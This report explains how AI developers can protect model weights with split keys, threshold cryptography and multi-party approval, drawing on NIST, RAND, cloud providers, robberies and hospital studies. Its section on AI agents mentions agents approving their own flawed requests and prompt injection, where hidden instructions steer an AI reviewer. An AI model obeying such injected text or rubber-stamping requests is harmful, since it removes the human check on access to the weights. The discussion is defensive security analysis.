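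The calculation also assumes that someone notices a missing share and replaces it. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share each year and nobody checks for five years, each has a 22.6% chance of having lost it, and the chance that a 3-of-5 key is unusable is about 8%. A regular test in which each holder proves that their share still works prevents most of this risk.

### Using the key without putting it back together

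Shamir's scheme protects the key while the shares are apart, but the holders have to combine them to use the key, so one machine briefly holds the whole key. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, executives insert magnetic cards into a device that rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir pointed out that the device stores no secret, so nobody needs to protect it against inspection. But someone who had altered its software could make it keep the key the next time three honest executives used it.

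The same problem arises when the developer first creates the shares, because the machine that divides the key has to hold the whole key. If an employee generates the key on a laptop and hands out five shares, the scheme works only if neither the employee nor the laptop keeps a copy.

One way around this is to use a hardware security module (HSM), which can generate the key internally and never release it. In an arrangement called an HSM quorum, each holder gets a smart card, and the device performs an operation only after enough holders, such as three of five, have presented their cards. The cards usually hold credentials or shares of a secret that unlocks the device, so even all five together don't contain the key. The whole key is still in one place, but the device is designed to prevent even its operators from extracting it. The developer still has to trust the manufacturer and the device's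 internal software, and to protect any backup.

Threshold cryptography avoids having the whole key in any one place. Each holder's computer does part of the calculation with its own share, and another program combines the results. Many public-key systems decrypt a message by raising a number *c* to a secret power *d*. If two holders have shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ that add up to *d*, then *c*ᵈ = *c*ᵈ¹ × *c*ᵈ². Each holder calculates one factor and sends only the result. For example, 2² × 2³ = 4 × 8 = 32, which equals 2⁵, so the holders can get the answer without anyone needing to know the exponent 5. In a real system, the numbers are so large that nobody can work out a holder's share from the result.

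This also works with Shamir's shares, because the holders recover the secret by adding multiples of their shares. In the earlier example, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by 10 and 8 and add the products. The sum is 10 × 1 + 8 × 15 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public. Each holder can multiply their own share in private and use the product as their part of the secret power. The holders can also generate the shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key.

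A thief must now break into several computers, because the shares are no longer combined on one. This arrangement requires more software and more messages between computers, and it can fail in new ways. In the basic version of Shamir's scheme, for example, a dishonest holder who submits a false share makes the others calculate the wrong key. They will notice when decryption fails, but they may not know who submitted the false share. More elaborate schemes add checks that identify it.

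### NIST's search for threshold schemes

NIST published its first report on threshold schemes in March 2019 and the final version of its call for submissions almost seven years later, according to its list of publications. In that call, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask for methods that generate keys, sign, encrypt or decrypt while the secret key stays divided among several parties. The results must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary method, so a company could encrypt a file in the usual way and have the parties decrypt it together, without changing the file's format.

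The call requires more than Shamir's original scheme provides. Teams must prove that their methods stay secure when an attacker controls some of the parties and makes them break the rules. They must also argue that the methods withstand an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt during the calculation, and discuss how to recover from one who moves between parties over time. Such an attacker is more realistic than a thief whose chance of success against each holder is independent of the others.

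By November 2026, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks, and its page on the call listed 60 entries. Many of these are for digital signatures, and only three cover NIST's standard symmetric algorithms, which include the AES cipher. This matters for model weights because developers commonly wrap data keys with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Splitting the work of AES among several computers is harder than multiplying two powers together, because AES repeatedly scrambles its data in ways that don't reduce to simple addition.

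NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions, which will include working code and test results. The agency says it aims to create a public body of reference material, along with a report that may recommend further steps. A developer who wants a threshold method today can find published designs and commercial products, but NIST's call is still some way from producing a standard.

NIST is also revising its general advice on managing keys, the source of the definition of split knowledge quoted above. In their draft, Barker and Barker (2025) discuss keys used to store other keys, such as wrapping keys, separately from keys used to establish other keys.

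### Split keys in practice

The best-known HSM quorum protects the root key of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). Computers use DNS to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The chain of signatures leads up to this single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, one in Virginia and one in California.

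Several times a year, staff and trusted volunteers from the internet community meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony, a scripted procedure that ICANN films and streams to the public. Each site has seven volunteers who control access to smart cards in locked boxes, and at least three must take part before the module can sign anything. The original design also gave seven other volunteers shares for recovering a backup, which required at least five of them.

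Under the 5% assumption, a 3-of-7 quorum would become unusable about 0.0006% of the time, and a thief would get enough cards about 0.4% of the time. The quorum therefore protects better against losing the use of the key than against theft, which makes sense for a service that the whole internet relies on. The guards, safes and cameras offset some of the extra risk of theft, since a thief with three cards would still have to reach the module.

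A ceremony also depends on things that all the holders share, such as a working safe and the ability to travel. ICANN had problems with both in 2020, although all seven volunteers still had what they needed. In February, it had to postpone a ceremony because a lock on a safe had failed. Two months later, the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling, so ICANN held the ceremony with a small staff while volunteers followed it remotely, and produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three.

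HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, uses Shamir's scheme. Vault encrypts everything it stores and starts up sealed, meaning it can't decrypt its own data. By default, Vault divides the key that unseals it into five shares, and three holders must enter theirs. Vault then reconstructs the key in memory and starts answering requests.

When an administrator first sets up Vault, it can display all five shares on that person's screen. Vault can instead encrypt each share for its intended holder, but the administrator has to choose that option. Splitting the key protects the stored data from someone who steals the disk, but once three holders have unsealed Vault, it stays open until it restarts or someone seals it. During that time, a single employee or program with the right permission can read a secret without the holders' approval.

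Many companies find even unsealing inconvenient, because a server that restarts overnight has to wait for three key holders. Vault therefore offers automatic unsealing, which uses a cloud key management service or a hardware security module instead of the key holders. Anyone who takes over both the server and its permission to use the service or module can then unseal Vault without a quorum.

The clearest recent failure was in an online election run by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's academic cryptographers. The election was planned for 13 October to 14 November 2025, according to the association's election page. It used Helios, a voting system that encrypts votes. Three members of the election committee served as trustees, and each generated a public and a private key. All three had to use their private keys before anyone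 could see the result.

One of the trustees, Moti Yung, lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. The association explained that the committee had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to change the outcome or read individual votes. Without Yung's key, the association had no technical way to obtain the result, so it annulled the election.

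Helios combines a separate decryption share from each trustee, so the trustees did not have to bring their private keys together. This more advanced technique, in which the key is never whole, did not prevent the loss, because the weakness was the threshold, the number of shares needed to decrypt. heise online's *WTF* observed that the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. On the 5% assumption, the chance of a lockout was about one in seven.

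*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 threshold. One reader of the post asked how two trustees could now be enough if the purpose was to stop two from colluding. Another suggested a 3-of-5 threshold, which would survive two lost keys and still defeat two colluding trustees. That seems the better design, provided the association could find five people who would look after their keys.

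### What splitting can do for model weights

An AI developer could most easily use a split key for rare tasks, such as opening an archive of old models, restoring a backup, or starting the key management system that holds the wrapping keys. The developer can wait a few hours for three people to provide their shares, and an attacker who controls one employee's account cannot reconstruct the key.

Requiring several people to supply shares is impractical for everyday use. Inference servers load the model whenever they start, and a large service may start many of them in a day without human involvement. If three people had to supply shares each time, they would soon do little else and would probably stop checking the reason for each request. The key management system therefore normally accepts a server's credential alone, so a thief who steals that credential doesn't need the holders' shares.

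Threshold decryption doesn't entirely solve this problem. It can keep the wrapping key divided at all times, but it outputs the data key, which the server needs whole to decrypt the weights. A developer could make each computer that holds a share check requests separately, so that a thief would have to get past several checks. But the extra computers add little protection if they all accept the same stolen credential.

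A recovery route can also undo the split. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in technical operations, legal departments or law enforcement may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. RAND was particularly worried about these "break glass" arrangements because they bypass the other defences and some of these departments know little about technology. If the legal department keeps a full copy of a 3-of-5 key in its safe, a thief who opens the safe gets the key without having to collect three shares.

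At SL5, the level meant to resist the most capable states, RAND therefore rules out every alternative way of retrieving a key that protects the weights, so if the key is lost, the data are lost too. Spare shares seem compatible with this rule, since a 3-of-5 scheme still requires at least three people to recover the key. But the rule does not allow a master copy to be kept in case three holders lose their shares.

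If a key protects the only copy of a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, a 14.3% chance of losing a 3-of-3 key means an expected loss of about $11 million. With a 3-of-5 key, the expected loss falls to about $90,000. A developer could reduce the risk further by keeping a second copy of the model under a different split key, but thieves would then have two copies to target. RAND's rule allows for permanent loss because RAND ranks keeping the weights secret well above keeping them available at SL5, though a company that has just spent months training a model may disagree with that ranking.

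Even a perfectly managed split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once a server has decrypted them, their safety depends on the security of the hardware and the software that reads them, and on limits to what can leave the machine. Without these protections, an administrator who can read the server's memory can copy the whole model without using any of the five key shares.

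## Requiring more than one person to approve access

With multi-party approval, software runs an action only after someone other than the requester has approved it. This can protect model weights at points where a split key cannot. It can also cover actions that don't involve a key, such as deleting a log or changing an access list.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to find out when in training a model learned to refuse dangerous questions. She needs one checkpoint for six hours on eight servers. Most of the steps in this hypothetical case come from systems that Google and Amazon describe for protecting other sensitive data.

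The researcher starts with no access to the checkpoint. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* calls this "access on demand". Staff are eligible for a role but get its powers only when they ask and someone agrees. Her request names the checkpoint, the servers, the program she will run and the time she needs. Besides requiring approval, the system must check who is asking, from which device, and whether she belongs to the group that may ask. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, the software opens a request only if the requester already has permission for the operation, and she must still have it when the request is approved, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*. If the researcher changes teams at noon and loses her permission, an approval at one o'clock has no effect.

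She also has to give a reason. Anyone can type "debugging" into a free text box. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains that Google uses references that software can check, such as a bug report or customer case number. Here the system can confirm that a ticket for the experiment exists, belongs to her and names the same checkpoint. A person has to judge whether a smaller model would do just as well, because the system can't check that.

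The system should send the researcher's request to a fixed group, since she could otherwise pick the colleague who asks the fewest questions, and it should refuse any vote from her own accounts. Choosing the group is harder, because a close colleague understands the experiment but may not want to offend her, while a stranger may approve something they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues add that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. For model weights, a sensible pair would be one person from the research group and one from security who reports to a different manager.

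The approvers then need to see exactly what they are approving, and the system must cancel the approval if any detail changes. The approval should identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. A file name isn't enough, because someone could put a different model under the same name after the vote. The approval should also include a hash of the researcher's program. Otherwise she could get approval for a harmless test and then run a program that copies the checkpoint.

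The system must also verify that each vote comes from the right person. In February 2026, AWS began emailing approvers a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes for their vote to count (AWS, 2026). This was meant to stop administrators of its login service from resetting approvers' credentials and voting in their place. Before that, requiring three votes could offer little protection against one such administrator, and it may still offer little if the same administrator can read the approvers' email.

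Barrett and colleagues describe a similar weakness in company laptops. If they all run the same centrally managed software, an attacker who breaks into one can often break into several and use them to approve their own request. For very risky operations, Google therefore makes the requester also confirm on a specially secured phone. This stops an attacker who controls only the laptops, but not a dishonest requester, who would simply confirm.

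After the vote, the system gives the researcher a credential that works only for this checkpoint, on these eight servers, for six hours. Google's temporary grants typically last less than a day. The servers must enforce the time limit themselves, because withdrawing permission may not be enough. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, warns that someone removed from a group may keep access until the next time they open the file. A program that has already loaded the weights doesn't need to open the file again, so the system has to stop the program and clear the servers' memory when the six hours are up.

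A time limit also protects weights less than it protects most secrets. Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, so someone with six hours of access could copy it thirteen times. The grant has to restrict where data can go as well as how long access lasts.

The system logs the request, the reason, the votes and the commands somewhere that neither the researcher nor her approvers can edit. The log is most useful if it records each action. Barrett and colleagues point out that you can't tell much about what someone did from a record showing only that they opened an interactive session, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions.

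Unanswered requests must expire too. AWS closes a request after 24 hours and counts a missing response as a rejection. Without such a limit, a request could stay open long after the experiment that justified it had ended.

### Which actions need approval

A rule that covers only reading the weights is easy to avoid, because several other actions can expose them or hide a theft.

- Exporting the weights takes them outside the servers that the developer can monitor and limit.
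- Changing the access rules lets an administrator give their own account standing permission, so that they never need to make a request.
- Changing code that touches the weights can turn an honest researcher's approved job into a theft, if the altered program sends a second copy elsewhere.
- Switching off or deleting logs removes the evidence. NIST has a control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces.
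- Changing the approver list lets one person add an accomplice, or reduce the number of votes needed to one.

Once every invited member of an AWS approval team has accepted, an administrator needs the team's approval to change its members, lower its threshold or delete it, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. The administrator also needs approval to detach the team from the asset it protects, since that would bypass the team. But the administrator still chooses the first members and threshold. If that person is dishonest, these rules will make a bad choice harder to undo, so someone else should check the initial setup.

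Two-person approval should protect model weights against destruction as well as theft. NIST lists two-person controls for deleting backups and wiping storage media. These controls matter to a developer whose archive holds the only copy of a checkpoint.

### What RAND and NIST require

RAND's strictest approval rule at SL3, the first level to address insiders, covers full copies of the weights, such as those made when a developer sets up a new data centre. Each time, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve a fixed number of copies. The developer monitors and records the copying.

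RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and says it is critical that nobody can bypass this. Examples of a bypass are a "force submit" button in the code-review tool, direct access to the files outside that tool, and a known flaw in the software. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they run, which RAND acknowledges may cause a significant delay. Nobody should have persistent access, so permissions need periodic renewal.

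RAND also limits how many people can make each kind of request. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. These limits help approvers, who can learn what a normal copy request looks like when only 20 people can make one.

At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code that controls access to the weights and the change taking effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' laptops could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight, before other people had time to notice and block it. RAND also wants guards and digital systems to prevent one person, or even two people together, from physically reaching the machines without further approval.

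NIST's control AC-3(2), on dual authorization, requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands or actions before they run. Each organisation chooses which ones, so a company could satisfy the control without requiring dual approval to export its weights. NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder.

A separate NIST control, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, applies the idea to system changes. It requires two *qualified* individuals, who have the skills to judge whether a change is correct and are accountable for it. This closes a gap in AC-3(2), whose wording would allow an approver who has the authority to approve a command but doesn't understand what it does.

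Neither RAND's two-person rule for code nor AC-3(2) makes clear whether the requester counts as one of the two people. If the requester does count, someone trying to steal weights or keys needs approval from only one corrupt or careless colleague instead of two. A developer should write down which version it uses.

NIST also used to say, in an older version of AC-3(2) that Tenable reproduces, that organisations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. It now advises them to consider the risk of using dual authorization in such cases. The new advice suits model weights better, since a second approval can still be useful in an emergency even if it is slow.

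### How AWS and Google do it

The AWS service provides nearly the same workflow ready-made. A team has three to 20 approvers and needs at least two approvals, according to AWS re:Post, the company's help site. When someone attempts a protected operation, AWS holds it and emails the team. Each approver can see who made the request, from which account, and what it would do. If the threshold is three out of five, AWS runs the operation automatically after the third approval, using the requester's permissions.

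The main limitation is that the service covers few operations. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations in only two services, one for backups and one for managing the cryptographic keys that companies use for card payments. Ordinary reads from storage are not on the list, so an AI developer couldn't use multi-party approval to control each researcher's access to a checkpoint. The developer could keep a backup of the weights in a protected vault and require a vote before anyone restores it. The request can come from a separate, clean account, which helps if an attacker has taken over the main one.

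Google's system covers much more of a company's daily work. In June 2024, Google Cloud described a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe, meant to remove direct human access to the machines and programs that run Google's services. Most staff cannot log in to those machines, so they send commands to a "safe proxy", a program that accepts only certain commands and runs them for the employee. Harmless commands, such as checking how busy a machine is, run immediately. Deleting or reading data requires another authorised person's approval.

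Barrett and colleagues explain that an approver can be much more confident about one narrow action than about a broad role. An approver knows what "restart server 12" will do, but approving "act as administrator until 5 p.m." mostly means trusting the requester.

Google also applies a similar rule to software. Most of the programs that run its services, including the most critical ones, must come from code that a second person has reviewed, and the system checks this before each program starts.

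All of this comes from Google's own description of its practices. Google says some services need more time to adopt the latest controls, and it doesn't say how the controls apply to the weights of its AI models. But the description shows that approval for individual commands can work at a very large company.

Smaller suppliers have built similar systems. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company, describes how one at the data company Snowflake blocks a protected command and asks for a business reason before notifying the approvers. North Pole Security's *Multi-Party Approval (MPA)* describes a Mac management product that lets customers attach an approval rule to almost any type of request. An AI developer that builds its own tools for handling weights could likewise set one rule for running test questions and a stricter one for copying them.

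### Emergency access

An approval system can lock out the people who need to repair it. A faulty update might make it reject everyone, or the approval service might stop working just as customers lose access to the model. Most organisations therefore keep a way to skip normal approval, often called "break glass" after the glass over some fire alarms. NIST's catalogue includes such an override for threats to human life or to an organisation's critical work. The organisation must decide in advance who may use it and when, and must keep an audit record.

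According to slides from a 2019 talk about Google's system, published by USENIX, an engineer should first contact the team that runs the approval service if it fails. If that doesn't work, the engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert security staff.

Emergency access may be an attacker's easiest way in. RAND worries about emergency access to encryption keys, and also notes that systems with multi-party approval commonly have an urgent route around it and that companies often neglect such alternative routes. An attacker may also be able to cause the emergency, and so choose when the weakest rules apply. RAND describes how someone could deliberately disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to repair it, bypass their usual defences.

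The most useful way to limit emergency access is to restrict what it can do. Glean, which sells AI search software to companies, has an emergency system for repairing customers' installations. According to Glean, the system's temporary credentials allow infrastructure commands but block access to customers' data. An AI developer could likewise let engineers restart servers or undo an update without letting them read the weights. Repairing an outage rarely requires anyone to copy the model out of the data centre. If emergency access doesn't allow copying, an attacker who triggers an outage gains much less.

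Google requires a second person's approval for access to its most critical services, even in an emergency. The only exception is when staff are locked out of the systems they would use to request approval. Google keeps the keys for that exception offline on tamper-resistant hardware and keeps a complete transcript of each session that uses them. Google Cloud says that its engineers can proceed without the customer's approval during an outage that affects customer data, but they must still be on the access list for that data, and the security team audits what they do.

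A developer without such hardware could put the emergency credential in a sealed envelope in a safe, so that a broken seal shows someone has used it. Or it could split the credential among several holders with a threshold scheme. Either way, the developer should replace the credential after each use, since whoever used it may have kept a copy.

Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting emergency access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running, and monitoring every use. They would allow one type of emergency access only from particular rooms with extra physical security. An alarm should alert people outside the engineer's team as soon as emergency access is used, because a report the next morning would be too late if the weights can be copied out in 27 minutes.

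Emergency access should also end automatically, because people forget to cancel it once the crisis is over. An older version of NIST's catalogue, copied in SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, requires systems to remove or disable emergency accounts automatically after a set time. The organisation chooses the time limit, and even an hour is long for an account that can reach model weights.

Google reviews the use of emergency access in two ways. Teams look at their own cases, for example at a weekly meeting, because colleagues can notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't seem to need. A central group looks for signs of a break-in across many teams, since an attacker who moves from one team to another may do too little in each to attract attention. Reviews also show which tasks need a safer tool. If engineers use emergency access every week to fix the same problem, they are doing routine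 work under weaker controls.

Reviewing access after the fact can deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it can't bring back stolen weights. It is therefore a poor main safeguard for model weights, though a reasonable one for many business systems.

### What approval costs

Requiring a second person's approval can delay access. A guide to securing databases for the US military, published on STIG Viewer (2012), warned about these delays. AWS advises against using its multi-party approval service for operations that must run immediately, or where the risk doesn't justify the work of managing approvers.

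Approving requests can take a lot of time. Suppose 200 researchers each make three requests a week, and each request takes two approvers five minutes each. That is 100 hours a week, or full-time work for two and a half people. If ten senior researchers share it, each has to judge 24 requests a day on top of their own work. They will be tempted to approve without reading, and a rushed approval may be worse than none if the company relies on it. Even approvers who read carefully may miss some misuse.

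A company can reduce waiting by adding approvers. If each one has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, a team of three will provide two votes in that time about 90% of the time, and a team of five more than 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that approvers are busy at different times. But a larger team also gives an attacker more people to deceive or bribe, so the company shouldn't add approvers just to make up for those who never answer. AWS counts approvers as inactive if they have failed to respond in two or more sessions. Its *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test request every 90 days to check that a team still works.

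Delay is most dangerous during an attack, when the security team may need to cut off an account at once. An organization can require two people to grant access but let one person remove it. If someone removes access by mistake, a colleague can restore it. Some removals are harmful, though. AWS requires approval to revoke access to a restored backup, presumably because an attacker could use that operation to block a recovery.

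Requiring a second person's approval can sometimes make a response faster. Changing a setting through the usual process may involve editing a file, waiting for a code review and releasing an update. Barrett and colleagues say that a direct command approved by a second person can avoid these steps without giving any one engineer broad powers.

The main way to reduce the burden of multi-party approval is to need fewer approvals. If an automated tool can do a routine job safely, nobody has to approve each run. Google says that under its Zero Touch Prod project, every change to its live systems must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through audited emergency access. Google Cloud says that safe proxies have largely removed the need for temporary grants of access, and that these are exceedingly rare for its most sensitive roles. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible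 because tasks such as restarting a server are easy to define in advance.

Multi-party approval is harder to apply to research. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, need full access to the weights. Since researchers often can't plan each step in advance, approving one session would be more practical, in an environment that lets them run anything but lets very little data out. The approvers would then judge the environment and its limits without needing to understand every command.

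If all but 60 of the 600 weekly requests in the example moved to such environments or to automated tools, the time spent on votes would fall from 100 hours a week to ten. Each approver would see two or three requests a day and have time to ask questions.

### AI agents as requesters and approvers

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, already do some of the work that requires access. The formal rules don't prevent an agent from requesting it. AWS says a requester can be an "individual or entity", and NIST's general rules on access cover both users and programs acting for them.

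Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how a typical AI developer might control coding agents it uses internally. They built their example from public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and don't claim any company works exactly this way. In the example, an agent can run commands that start with words on an approved list and usually needs a person's approval for anything else.

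They are concerned that people can't review changes as fast as agents make them. An agent that asked for approval once a minute would make 480 requests in an eight-hour day. If each request took five minutes to review, this would keep five people busy full-time, even with only one approver per request. Carlucci and colleagues also list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks when people review code written by agents. A developer can limit both problems by capping how many requests an agent may make and automatically rejecting the excess so that it doesn't pile up in an approver's inbox.

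Another gap concerns who writes the list of approved commands. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the systems that enforce access rules but don't name anyone responsible for the rules themselves. Companies may have such people internally, but if they don't, the list can grow one reasonable exception at a time until agents can do a great deal without approval, even though nobody decided they should. Adding a command to the list changes the access rules, so it should need two people's approval, like any other change to those rules.

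Letting an agent approve requests is harder to justify. An agent could check every request against its ticket at any hour and flag a checkpoint that doesn't match. It wouldn't be afraid to refuse a senior manager. But NIST's wording assumes that approvers are people, and its control for system changes also makes them accountable. Barrett and colleagues describe approval as valuable partly because employees who try something malicious risk disciplinary action. A company can switch an agent off, but that may not deter it and wouldn't compensate anyone for a lost model.

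An agent may also not judge requests independently. If the same model makes and reviews a request, a flaw that leads it to make a bad request may also lead it to approve one. An attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the text of the request, a technique called prompt injection. Using a different model as the reviewer would help with shared flaws but might not prevent prompt injection.

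For now, it seems safest to let agents reject or flag requests but not cast any of the required approval votes. An agent's mistake would then delay a request until a person corrected it. As agents become more reliable, companies will be tempted to let them approve low-risk requests, which may be fine for actions such as reading a usage report. Letting agents approve weight exports would save little time, because these requests should be rare.

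Each agent needs its own identity and a named person who answers for it, whatever the agent is allowed to do. If an agent uses a researcher's credentials, the log can't show which of them acted. The system must also count an agent and the person who controls it as one party. Otherwise a researcher could have her agent approve her request, or approve a request she had told the agent to make. In either case, she would have decided alone to open the weights, even though the log would show two names.

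## How well a second person catches errors and misuse

Nobody appears to have published a trial of multi-party approval for model weights, so the share of bad requests a second person would stop is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Banks have used two-person rules for more than a century, and a few robberies show how thieves get past them, but not how many thefts the rules prevented. Hospitals have counted errors with and without a second check, but these were honest mistakes by nurses rather than attempts to steal. One experiment in computer administration is closer to an AI developer's work, but it had only nine participants.

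### From bank vaults to the NSA

Pedersen (2017) traces two-person control to the protection of money in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. In 1855, a British railway company carried £12,000 in gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys off the train. An employee gave a thief a wax impression of one key. The thief made his own impression of the other, which was kept in an unlocked cupboard.

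In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a safe-deposit vault opened or closed. Its main concern was liability, since customers sometimes claimed that property had vanished from their boxes. Pedersen found later rules like this in casinos, drug factories, aircraft cockpits and weapons stores. The earliest nuclear document he found dates from 1962. He suggests that these industries copied the banks, but he has no documents showing it.

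Pedersen also found no sign that any of these industries had formally asked whether two-person control would protect their assets from the threats they faced, so the practice's long use is weak evidence that it works. A company may keep such a rule because it helps settle who is to blame for a loss, even if it prevents few losses.

The closest precedent for an AI developer is the US National Security Agency (NSA). It adopted a two-person rule for access to sensitive information after Edward Snowden leaked details of its surveillance in 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). The NSA's director told a congressional committee that it had at least 1,000 system administrators. Like AI developers, the NSA has valuable files that many trusted people can reach, but it does not seem to have published any results from the rule.

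### Two robberies that needed two people

On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a warehouse belonging to the security company Brink's-Mat, near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the vault keys, and each knew only part of the combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them who the guards were and given them a front-door key and details of the alarm. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards, threatened them until they gave in, and left with three tons of gold.

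In December 2004, robbers held hostage the relatives of two Northern Bank employees in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. The next day the two men went to work as usual, waited for their colleagues to leave at six, and let the robbers in. The robbers took £26.5 million over two hours. A court later acquitted one of the employees of conspiring with them.

Two-person control stops a bad actor working alone, but not two people who agree to steal together or an attacker who can force both people to act. In the Brink's-Mat robbery, the combination was properly divided, but the robbers threatened the guards who held the parts. Background checks wouldn't have helped much either, because they screen for debts, crimes and dishonesty, and an honest employee may still open a vault to save a relative.

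A second person gives more protection if an attacker cannot easily reach both people at once. Pedersen describes an opening routine that a security consultant recommends to credit unions. One employee goes in alone and locks the door while a colleague watches from outside. The first employee must come out and give an agreed signal before they open the credit union, and if the signal takes too long, the colleague calls the police. An AI developer could put its approvers in different places and give them a code that appears to approve a request but alerts security.

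The approvers' names also need some protection, since such names were among the most useful things the Brink's-Mat insider could give the robbers. Picking approvers from a larger group only when a request arrives gives an attacker less time to find and threaten them. A waiting period, like the 24 hours RAND recommends for some code changes at SL4, would also force kidnappers to hold hostages longer.

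### What hospitals have measured

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney recorded how 298 nurses checked the 5,140 doses they gave to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know about the checks then compared the doses with the patients' charts. Except for timing errors, the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the totals include minor slips.

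The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, meaning the second nurse had to work without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second nurse part of the answer, such as the name of the drug.

| What the nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
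| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit from required checks, though it can't rule out a modest one. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses rarely did them.

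The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. Policy didn't require one for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one 416 times. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with these checks and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, perhaps because they felt unsure, so they may have had a specific doubt for the colleague to resolve. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in other ways.

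Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding her. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nursing hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Some trials have found a clearer benefit. In one randomised trial on hospital wards, double-checking cut the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a simulation in which Douglass and colleagues planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check identified errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to check singly. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with double-checking, two-thirds of the pairs missed the errors.

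The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how the researchers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still reports a lack of good evidence that double-checking benefits patients.

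These hospital results are a better guide to approvers' attention than to their ability to spot a thief. Unlike someone who gets a dose wrong by accident, a thief can word a request to avoid suspicion and send it late on a Friday. Theft should also be far rarer than medication errors, so an approver may see thousands of honest requests before a dishonest one, and will probably find it hard to stay alert. On the other hand, a thief who fears discovery may never make the request. The hospital studies can't measure this deterrent effect because the errors they count are accidental.

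### Why hearing the answer spoils the check

Suppose a nurse works out that a child needs 6 millilitres of a medicine, when the correct dose is 0.6. She shows a colleague the syringe and asks whether it holds 6 millilitres. The colleague sees that it does and says yes. An independent checker would work out the dose from the chart before looking at the syringe, so she would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

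Requests for access to weights usually prime the approver in the same way, by presenting a checkpoint and a reason to approve. An approver can make the check more independent by first reading the experiment's ticket and deciding which model and how much access the work needs, then comparing that with the request. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for exports of the weights and changes to the access rules.

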